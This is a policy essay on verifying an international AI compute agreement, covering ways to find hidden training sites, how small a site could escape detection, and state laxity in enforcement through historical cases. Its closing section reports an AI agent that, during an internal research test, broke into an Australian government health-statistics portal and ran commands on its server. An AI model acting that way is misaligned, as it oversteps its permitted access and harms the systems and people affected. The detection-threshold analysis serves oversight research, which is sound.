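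A firm may also be running the project while officials ignore signs of it, such as a warning about an undeclared data centre. Here the firm is the one breaking the rule on training, and the other members must show that officials knew, or had good reason to suspect, and did nothing. The best evidence would be in the government's own files.

Or the government may not know about the run. It is then the inspectors' most useful ally, because it can demand bills, search premises and question employees. A firm's crime alone does not mean that the state has backslid. The state has backslid if it used to look for undeclared sites and has stopped, for instance because it let its regulator shrink from 40 evaluators to ten.

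A satellite photograph can't show whether a government knew about a hidden training run. Its response to the evidence helps to settle this, since a government that did not know has good reason to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that a regime could presume that a state refusing to cooperate is breaking the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a breach. Making refusal a breach seems safer, because a government might refuse in order to protect an unrelated military secret.

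### Checking known chips and finding unknown ones

The same working paper, written by RAND researchers and two outside co-authors, had not been formally peer reviewed. It divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check declared uses of compute, confirming that a developer produced its model in the way it says and that the model has the properties the rules require. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses. A prohibited run could be hidden among the ordinary work of a data centre that inspectors know about, or it could take place in one they don't know exists. The compute accounting described earlier helps only with known data centres.

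Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to propose six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
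| Sensors such as power meters | Estimate a site's total compute, to compare with what its operator declares | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through a protected channel | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
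| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The paper argues that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, so verification could continue if one failed. This is plausible for declared data centres, though much of the technology does not exist yet. It seems optimistic for hidden ones. A power meter or a network tap measures only the chips it is connected to, and a security feature inside a chip is of little use if nobody can read what it recorded. Until such devices reach almost every large stock of chips, inspectors looking for hidden sites have only the three layers that depend on people. Those layers need little preparation, but the paper rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

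The paper calls satellite images and open-source information less robust than the six and treats them as supplements. Other proposals for AI agreements rely on them more. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, five include power monitoring and five protect whistleblowers. Two contain no method for finding hidden sites.

### What a large run leaves behind

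Inspectors can start with the chips, since somebody made and sold each one. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and did not name the company that owned 4.5 million of them. It attributed 1.12 million of those to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough and generous upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because reaching it would require one owner to hold every missing chip.

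Sales records are unreliable when chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily used in hidden training runs, but the last reliable record of each one names the wrong buyer or country.

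Investigators without official powers can uncover some of these trails. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about half a year. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities and institutes paid, these shipments would amount to about 450 chips, a tiny part of Epoch's estimate. A search of public records can therefore prove that diversion happens without showing how much of it there is.

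At the same price, 10,000 chips would cost about $300 million, not including the building. Payments of that size pass through banks and usually need several people's approval, so two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence. Inspectors could also ask a ministry or company to explain an unusually large equipment purchase.

Constructing a large data centre normally leaves records long before the chips arrive. Large data centres have diesel generators in case the grid fails, and in the United States these often need an air-quality permit. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes reading hundreds of these permit files. One, in a Texas database, contained 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project under the name Longhorn Data Center. A state running a secret project could keep its own permits out of public databases, so these records are much more useful for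 finding a firm that is hiding from its government.

Running 10,000 H100-equivalents takes 10 megawatts, which over a year comes to 88 gigawatt-hours, or roughly the consumption of 8,000 American homes. Unlike demand in an office or a shopping centre, demand at such a site hardly falls at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories have equally steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some of them up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors can therefore use power records to identify buildings worth visiting, provided that the utility will share them.

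Nearly all the electricity used in a training run turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outside, where a satellite can see it. A 10-megawatt site could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A small building with a lot of cooling equipment is therefore suspicious.

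The same equipment helps analysts estimate a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the capacity of Google's Nebraska data centre at 199,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about chips. It lists Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively. A photograph of a roof can show that a building could train a large model, but not whether it is doing so or for whom.

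Finally, a covert run needs engineers to install the chips and keep them running, and researchers to design the run and fix it when it fails. Suppose 200 people know enough to report the run, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. Assuming independence overstates how well a whistleblower programme would work, because a state would choose loyal staff and could threaten all of them at once. Whistleblowers would need protection abroad as well as at home, and a programme is likely to work best against a private firm in a country with independent courts.

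Intelligence agencies may learn more than any of these methods reveal, but they often can't say how they learned it. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules barred it from buying, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The claim may well be right, but other members of an international regime would have to decide whether to punish a state on the word of its main rival, and many would want evidence they could check.

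### How small a site can be found

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size these traces fade. Their main evidence on satellite detection is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to pick out data centres from images. In the available sample, it identified every site above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller sites, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

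The cooling equipment explains most of the difference. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators tend to use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the facility could fit in a shipping container, and its cooling units would look like ordinary air conditioning. The electricity demand is no longer distinctive either, because 100 kilowatts is similar to what a mid-sized business uses, and there are millions of such businesses.

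If a member were trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think concealing one at the upper end would be difficult. They base this judgement on the available evidence, since nobody has tested the detection methods against a state doing its best to defeat them.

The 10-megawatt boundary rests on a single small study. Its four missed sites show that small data centres are hard to see, but they are too few to establish the size below which detection fails. Testing a classifier also requires knowing which pictures show data centres, so the test sites are ones that somebody had already found. Searching a whole country is harder. If a country had 100,000 sizeable buildings and the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have 1,000 false alarms to rule out. The paper acknowledges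 that intelligence agencies may do better than open research suggests, and that combining several methods raises the odds of detection.

AI supercomputers are hard to find from public data even when their owners are not hiding them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems found in public data and estimates that they make up only 10 to 20 per cent of those in existence. Epoch told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that some sites are too obscure for any news report or database, and that many smaller ones, below 100 megawatts, could add up to a lot of compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one check among several.

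Koopmanschap and Barten's most useful argument is that if the regime tracks every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, no new chips can reach a hidden one, so inspectors need to search thoroughly only when a member joins. A member that kept back chips when it joined would have made a false first declaration, so it would never have fully complied and would not be backsliding. A member that was honest at the start would later have to divert chips from monitored sites or tamper with deliveries, which would create discrepancies with records that inspectors already hold. The search at accession therefore also does much to protect the regime against later covert runs.

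The analysis assumes that members carry out the controls properly. It does not model how, say, China and the United States would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what would happen after a discovery. Even a perfect tracking system would expose nothing if it were run by the state that operates the secret site, so the result depends on who employs the inspectors.

### How long inspectors have

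The time available depends on the number of chips and the size of the run. If each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, as assumed earlier, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would take about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about 29 days for one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
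| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The figures could easily be out by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations a second in a less precise, 8-bit number format. A developer that did the whole run in that format, still at 40 per cent of the peak, would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in about 146 days. A team that can't hire freely or ask a manufacturer for help would probably get less out of its chips and take longer.

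The table shows that a lower threshold can be broken at a smaller site, which is harder for inspectors to find. MIRI's draft agreement forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month at a site much too small for satellites to find reliably. The loosest proposed ban starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips almost eight years. Finishing within a year would take about 100,000 chips. A regime therefore probably cannot police a strict limit by satellite. MIRI's answer is to monitor nearly all chips, so that fewer are left for a hidden site.

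Annual inspections are clearly too slow for the shorter runs, but inspectors can also find a site while it is being built. If the combined methods have a 5 per cent chance of exposing a 10,000-chip site in any month, and the site takes 18 months to build and equip, the chance of finding it before training begins is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent. A 290-day run raises that to about 76 per cent, and a 29-day run to only about 62 per cent. Under these invented but not unreasonable numbers, inspectors gain far more from watching construction and deliveries than from trying to detect the training itself. A member that converts an existing building would give inspectors less time to find the site before training begins. Discovery after the run has ended is of limited use, because the finished model is a file that its owners can copy and move.

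### The AI Futures estimates

The most detailed attempt to estimate how much a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, the American non-profit behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development ends badly. Its sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends slowing AI down so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to place their chips in data centres that both can audit. A supplement models a covert project by a party that cheats.

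The main estimate is that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with 80 per cent confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Readers quoted it in the discussion under AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post on further research. The model's median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though according to a reply in the same discussion, this is before accounting for detection. Both figures can hold only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins.

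A hidden 1 per cent of chips, or 1.5 million H100s, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. The project argues that such an effort would still fall far behind the monitored companies. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives his own views in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that the two governments could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records can be used to trace the rest. The remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that their owner gains a decisive advantage.

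That conclusion depends on how much a shortage of compute slows research. AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, which the project doesn't claim, a hidden team with a hundredth of the compute would need 36 years to do what takes one year at full speed, with an interval from about 12 to 64 years. The project's estimate is sensitive to the rate of software progress, which it calls its largest source of uncertainty.

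The scenario makes several assumptions that favour the regime. The United States carries out its policies competently. The two governments become confident that nobody can steal finished models from the monitored data centres, and they keep hidden teams from learning much by distilling those models. They also hold back progress in algorithms while letting compute grow, on the reasoning that ideas spread to covert projects and chips do not. The smuggling estimate gives some reason to doubt American competence, since 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about 3 per cent of the chips in Epoch's worldwide tally, if the two counts use the same unit. But the scenario includes foreign auditors in Chinese data centres and cooperation from Beijing, and the export controls had neither.

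In the discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant objected that researchers may publish a much more efficient way to train AI, after which a modest hidden site would be enough. The project replied that the plan already tries hard to slow such discoveries, but the objector wanted it to also restrict what researchers may publish. Another participant answered that the American and Chinese governments would then both know the efficient method and could each use it in secret, probably with more compute than any private group. Under the research post, a reader asked what would prevent a hidden project from rediscovering forbidden algorithms. The published replies describe nothing that would prevent this, and the plan relies on the hidden team having too few chips to do so quickly.

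Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster, has criticised the plan for letting the world's stock of chips grow while rules keep them from being used for the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, governments could quickly redirect an enormous amount of compute, which he calls dry tinder. Searching for hidden sites would not reduce the danger he describes, because it comes from monitored chips in a member that stops complying. AI Futures Project lists his concern among its reasons to explore a version of the plan that limits compute instead.

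The project's team members say they had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain about their estimates. They also want someone to study how often past agreements decayed, which would help estimate the chance that a member starts cheating in the tenth year. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company's column on the scenario, reports corrections and updates to the supplements as late as 23 September, so the estimates may have changed since readers first quoted them.

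### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union hid a large part of its whale catch for about three decades while it belonged to the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits and protects the scarcest species under a 1946 convention. It did so with inspectors on board its ships. The rules required every factory ship, a large vessel that processed whales at sea, to carry at least two inspectors so that one could always be on duty. But the government whose flag the ship flew appointed and paid them.

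Soviet whaling fleets had production plans that rewarded tonnage, so they killed almost any whale they met, including protected ones. They reported their true catches to the ministry in Moscow, which kept the figures secret, and the government sent false ones to the International Whaling Commission. This was fully a state project, since the officials who should have stopped the breach set the targets that caused it.

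The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham, who reconstructed the catches from surviving records, estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales from 1948 to 1979. The government left almost 179,000 of them, a third, out of its reports. The worst case was the Southern Hemisphere humpback. The fleets killed about 48,000 and reported 2,710. Some 25,000 of these died in two Antarctic seasons, from 1959 to 1961. The fleets also reported more fin whales than they had caught, probably to account for the oil and meat from species they were not supposed to take. The totals could therefore look plausible even though the breakdown by species was false. A data centre might pass a check on its electricity use in the same way, by declaring permitted work that it had not done.

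Whaling stations on the east coast of Australia ran out of humpbacks and closed in 1962, and the catches that governments had reported could not explain such a sudden collapse. Like the gap in Greece's debt figures, this gave outsiders good reason to be suspicious but did not prove who was responsible. The IWC had no power to board a Soviet ship to find out.

Members had discussed putting foreign observers on whaling ships since the 1950s, but they had no working scheme until 1972, when the Soviet Union, Japan and others started to exchange observers. The large-scale falsification then mostly stopped, though some misreporting continued until the end of the decade. Who employed the observers seems to have mattered more than whether any were aboard, since Soviet inspectors had been on the ships all along.

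Hundreds of people worked on each fleet, and many must have known. Under the whistleblower calculation above, somebody would almost certainly have spoken out within a few years. Nobody did so effectively, because speaking to foreigners was dangerous and there was no protected channel. But some scientists who had sailed with the fleets kept evidence, including Dmitri Tormosov, who saved thousands of individual catch records.

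In November 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Alexey Yablokov, a biologist advising President Yeltsin on the environment, revealed the falsification at a conference in Texas. He repeated the account in *Nature* early the next year. Former fleet scientists then released their data, and the IWC could begin correcting its records, some 45 years after the first false reports. By then the data were useful mainly to historians and to biologists estimating how many whales there had once been. The North Pacific right whale, which Soviet ships had hunted illegally in the 1960s, was close to extinction on the eastern side of the ocean, where perhaps 30 remain.

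## Rules that are not enforced against domestic firms

Lax enforcement is a state's pattern of responding weakly to breaches it already knows about. For example, a regulator may know that a domestic firm trained a large model without a licence, or ignored an inspector's order, and do very little about it. This differs from granting a licence that the firm should not have received, because here the firm has broken a rule.

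Regulators can decline to open a case, close it early, let it run for years, or settle it for a sum too small to matter to the firm. Ministers can also suspend a case on grounds of national interest. Suspension is usually the easiest of these to see, since somebody has to give a reason for it. Delay is the hardest to criticise, because the regulator can truthfully say it is still investigating.

| What happens | Possible innocent explanation | Record that helps to test it |
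|---|---|---|
| No case | Weak evidence or trivial harm | A log of complaints, with a written reason for each refusal |
| Early closure | A witness withdrew or a legal argument failed | Who ordered the closure, and whether the investigators agreed |
| Delay | A complex case, appeals, too few staff | Time spent at each stage, compared with cases against foreign firms |
| Cheap settlement | The firm reported itself and cooperated | The penalty divided by what the firm gained |
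| Suspension | A real and serious threat to the country | Who assessed the threat, and when the case will resume |

### Discretion and shortage

Legal systems let prosecutors drop cases, and a state that pursued every late form would waste money and cause resentment. One dropped case is therefore weak evidence that a state is favoring its own firms. A lawful decision to drop a case should rest on reasons that would apply equally to a foreign firm, and officials should have recorded those reasons at the time.

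Comparing how a regulator treats domestic and foreign firms is a natural test for favouritism, but AI has few leading developers, so the numbers will be small. Suppose a regulator learns of ten breaches by domestic firms and ten by foreign firms, and opens cases on three of the domestic breaches and six of the foreign ones. If it treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large favouring domestic firms almost one time in five. With 40 breaches in each group and the same proportions, the probability falls below one in a hundred. A small regime would have to wait years for that many breaches, or examine individual case files instead.

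A staff shortage should slow foreign and domestic cases alike. If foreign firms get decisions within a year and domestic firms wait five, the regulator has investigators and is choosing where to send them. The comparison is not quite fair in a country that is home to the largest developers, because their cases will be the most complicated and their lawyers the best paid.

### Why a government would protect its own firms

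A leading AI company brings tax revenue, jobs and investment in data centres, and it may also supply the army and civil service. Its home government may fear that a penalty would delay the company's next model while developers in a rival country carry on. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that American and Chinese legislators both appeared to be backing away from stricter AI rules to avoid falling behind. The same argument applies equally to enforcing existing rules.

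The harm may also fall on people in other countries. If a model trained in one country damages computers in another, foreign diplomats will complain to the home government, but the firm's critics at home may not hear of it. Other members will suspect favouritism even when the government has a sound reason for leniency, so it needs to keep a record of its reasons.

### When a firm's breach becomes the state's

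International law does not normally hold a state responsible for what private companies do. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, set out exceptions. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. A state would therefore be responsible if its defence ministry ordered a firm to carry out a forbidden training run, but not just because a minister was pleased with the resulting model.

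A state can still be in breach because of its own failure to act. The duty of due diligence requires it to take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from harming other states. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court let Britain rely on inference, since Albania controlled the place where any direct evidence would be. Members of an AI regime would often need to be allowed to rely on inference too.

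In a 2010 dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice said that a state must not only adopt suitable rules but also enforce them with a certain vigilance, including against private operators. This is a duty of effort, so a state that supervised its firms seriously has met it even if one of them broke the rules and went unpunished. Courts expect more effort where the activity is more dangerous, but they have not specified how many inspectors or days this requires. An AI treaty could set those numbers, which would give other members a way to measure a state's effort.

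Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report companies' violations, to help determine whether a government is behind them. A host government would probably detect violations on its territory before international inspectors do, so its silence would suggest that it is complicit, while a report would point to the firm as the culprit.

The test is useful but needs two additions. A government may fail to report a breach only because it does not know what its firms are doing, so other members would want evidence that it knew, such as a complaint its officials had received. A government could also report a breach promptly and then let the firm go unpunished, so it should have to tell the other members, by a fixed date, what it did after reporting.

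### Ireland and European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives the lead in each cross-border case to one national authority, normally that of the country where the firm has its main European base. For Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and several others, that country is Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission also acts on behalf of citizens of other member states. These firms employ thousands of people in Ireland, and multinationals pay most of Ireland's corporation tax, so Ireland has more to lose than other member states from antagonising them.

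Complaints about the Irish data protection regulator's record are older than the GDPR. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook sending Europeans' data to the United States, and the Irish commissioner declined to investigate. The EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that national authorities must examine such complaints. Ireland fined Facebook's parent company over the transfers in May 2023, almost ten years after the complaint. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, claimed that 98 per cent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, a figure the commission disputed.

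The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities, which have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote, and the lead must follow the result.

| Case | What Ireland proposed | What it imposed after the board's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
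| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, 2023 | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook data transfers, 2023 | An order to stop, without a fine | The order and €1.2 billion |

The board made Ireland take a stricter position every time, but these cases may exaggerate the gap between Ireland and the other authorities. Those authorities have little reason to object when they think a draft decision is too harsh on another country's firm, so the disputed cases are mostly those where Ireland looked lenient.

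Ireland argues that these are the hardest cases in Europe, that Irish law entitles firms to a hearing at every stage, and that a hurried decision would fail in court. It can also point to its fines, which came to about €3.5 billion by January 2025, more than four times the total of any other country. Firms had paid less than 1 per cent of this, mainly because an Irish fine does not fall due until the appeals are over. The table shows that Ireland preferred lower penalties than its neighbours, but not whether it wanted to protect the firms or just disagreed about what fine was proportionate.

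The board can normally overrule a lead authority only once there is a draft decision, so the authority can avoid being overruled by never finishing one. Other national regulators can respond through an emergency procedure. In July 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, temporarily banned Meta from targeting Norwegians with advertising based on their behaviour, and then fined it a million kroner a day. In October the board told Ireland to extend the ban across Europe. The EU has since adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border investigations, normally 15 months, but it applies only from 2027. An AI regime that let one member's regulator decide for all would need to let the other members overrule that regulator by vote and set a deadline for its investigations.

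### Foreign bribery: Britain in 2006

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 obliges its members to prosecute their own firms for bribing foreign officials. Each member has an incentive to let its exporters go on bribing while everyone else stops. The negotiators tried to prevent this with Article 5, which says that investigations and prosecutions must not be influenced by national economic interest, the possible effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved.

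Britain's Serious Fraud Office had been investigating BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer, over payments connected with fighter-jet sales to Saudi Arabia. In December 2006 its director halted the Saudi part of the inquiry after Saudi representatives threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism and to abandon a new jet order if it continued. The government insisted that it had acted to protect security, not the contract. The High Court ruled in April 2008 that giving in to the threat was unlawful, but the House of Lords reversed this in July, accepting that the director could lawfully halt the inquiry because of the danger to British lives.

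Article 5 does not mention national security, so Britain could say that it had not weighed any of the considerations the article forbids. But the threat to security came entirely from damaged relations with another state, which is one of those considerations. A similar clause in an AI agreement would need to specify whether governments may consider security, because they could describe almost any case against a leading laboratory as a security threat.

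The convention's main sanction is peer review, in which officials from other members examine a country's laws and cases and publish what they find. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery expressed serious concern in 2007, sent examiners back to Britain, and in October 2008 sharply criticised the country's outdated bribery law. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, which made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery. Peer pressure probably hastened the new law but did not revive the Saudi inquiry. The largest penalty came from another member, the United States, where BAE pleaded guilty in 2010 to making false statements and paid a $400 million fine. In Britain it paid £30 million over a separate deal with Tanzania.

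### Foreign bribery: the United States since 2025

The United States, which had punished BAE, later reduced its own enforcement. In February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, for 180 days. According to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), the order also called for new guidelines that would put American interests and economic competitiveness first. The Justice Department issued them on 9 June, which in effect ended the pause after four months. Under these, prosecutors were to favour cases that involve drug cartels, harm to identifiable American companies, threats to national security or clear signs of corrupt intent. The department also closed some existing cases, according to Foley Hoag's *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* (2026).

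Enforcement has continued on a smaller scale. In the second half of 2025 two companies settled, and prosecutors indicted a third and won both trials they brought against individuals. By October 2026 the department's website listed one corporate enforcement action for the year, against the agricultural trader Scoular, according to McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*. In March the department had declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical company that had reported itself and gave up $1.2 million in profits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases under the same law, opened none in 2025, and none in the first half of 2026 according to the summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

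The Scoular settlement shows how to judge whether a penalty is large enough to deter a firm. Scoular's brokers paid Mexican officials more than $400,000 to overlook problems with its shipments. The payments saved Scoular more than $6.5 million, and it agreed to a penalty of a little over $10 million. Ignoring legal costs and damage to its reputation, a firm in the same position would expect to profit if it thought its chance of getting caught was below about 60 per cent. The settlement came seven years after the conduct ended in 2019.

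Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said in December 2025 that enforcement was not slowing down. Prosecutors still win convictions. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former sales manager pleaded guilty on 30 October 2026 over bribes in Latin America. But his company had settled in 2012, and he was the last of four executives to resolve his case. Any prosecutor must choose among cases, and cartels and large bribes are sensible priorities. Giving priority to cases that harmed American companies is harder to reconcile with Article 5, because it makes national economic interest a reason for choosing one case over another.

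Critics such as Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, blame the pause and staff cuts for weakening American enforcement. Carothers (2026), in *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, agrees that the administration is erasing earlier gains but thinks some sources of resilience remain. This is a strong candidate for backsliding as defined here. The United States, which had been the convention's most active enforcer, remains a member with the same statute, and its officials say they still enforce it, but it now brings fewer corporate cases.

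Peer review has a mixed record across the convention. For *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (2018), Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign investors in Vietnam using a method that let respondents admit to bribery without identifying themselves. They found that firms from member states bribed less once a tougher round of reviews began. But Transparency International, a campaign group that grades enforcement, counted seven active enforcers in 2018 and only two, the United States and Switzerland, in 2022. The reviews seem able to improve laws and worry companies, but much less able to make a reluctant government prosecute.

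### CFC-11

In a third case, outsiders could measure the breach itself instead of counting prosecutions. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required all its members to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, for ordinary uses by 2010. In 2018 American government scientists and their colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before, which meant that someone was emitting about 13,000 extra tonnes a year.

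Later in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using the gas, largely because it was cheap. In 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to show that annual emissions from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes. This accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The monitoring stations covered too little of the rest of the world to locate the remainder.

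China's government inspected more than a thousand foam firms and closed illegal production sites. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang sent a company manager to prison. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China fell back to roughly their earlier level.

The measurements could not show whether Chinese officials had known about the factories before 2018, so they do not settle whether enforcement had been lax or merely ineffective. They did show that the illegal production largely stopped, so nobody had to rely on the Chinese government's word. The response was also quick, perhaps because the offenders were small foam makers and not national champions. An AI regime would find it harder to get this result with a firm the government depended on, but it could still ask for evidence that a breach had ended, such as chips back under monitoring or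 a withdrawn model, instead of counting fines.

### The Australian portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get unpublished data from other sites, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It made the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

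OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a review of old test runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after the discovery, through a public inbox for tips about security flaws. The company said it had spent the interval "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australian staff opened the message the next afternoon, and it reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

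No treaty required the United States to do anything in this case, and the proposals for compute thresholds would not clearly cover an agent's behaviour during a test. A regime that did cover it would probably require the firm to tell its home regulator, and the home state to warn the victim, investigate and report back. The dates below are illustrative. They are based on the firm having 72 hours to report, which is the GDPR's limit for data breaches, and the home state having three more days to warn the victim. Counting from that warning, the home state has 30 days to decide whether to open a case and six months to finish it.

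| Step | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tells an American regulator | 14 August | It had no such duty towards Australia's benefit, and no report to a regulator is public |
| The United States warns Australia | 17 August | Australia heard from OpenAI on 10 September |
| American authorities decide whether to open a case | 16 September | They have announced no case about the portal |
| The United States reports the outcome | 17 February 2027 | Not yet due |

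On these dates Australia would have learned of the breach more than three weeks earlier. By December 2026 no American authority appears to have announced an investigation or a penalty over the portal. Officials may have acted in private, or may examine the incident as part of a wider inquiry into AI companies. Under Baker and colleagues' reporting test, American silence would count against the government only if it knew of the breach, and there is no public evidence of when it found out. The test therefore depends on the firm itself having a duty to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that notification was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Such duties are still uncommon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and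 Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

Due diligence also covers prevention. The breach went unnoticed for almost eight weeks, so other members would ask whether the United States required developers to monitor agents during internal tests, and whether anyone checked that they did.

Australia has not punished OpenAI either. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article says the agent's access broke no current law, but Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in September that it raised questions about whether the law had been broken. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident minor with regard to personal privacy.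 Declining to prosecute a first, unintended breach that exposed no patient's data is well within ordinary discretion, but declining to prosecute a second breach would be harder to defend.

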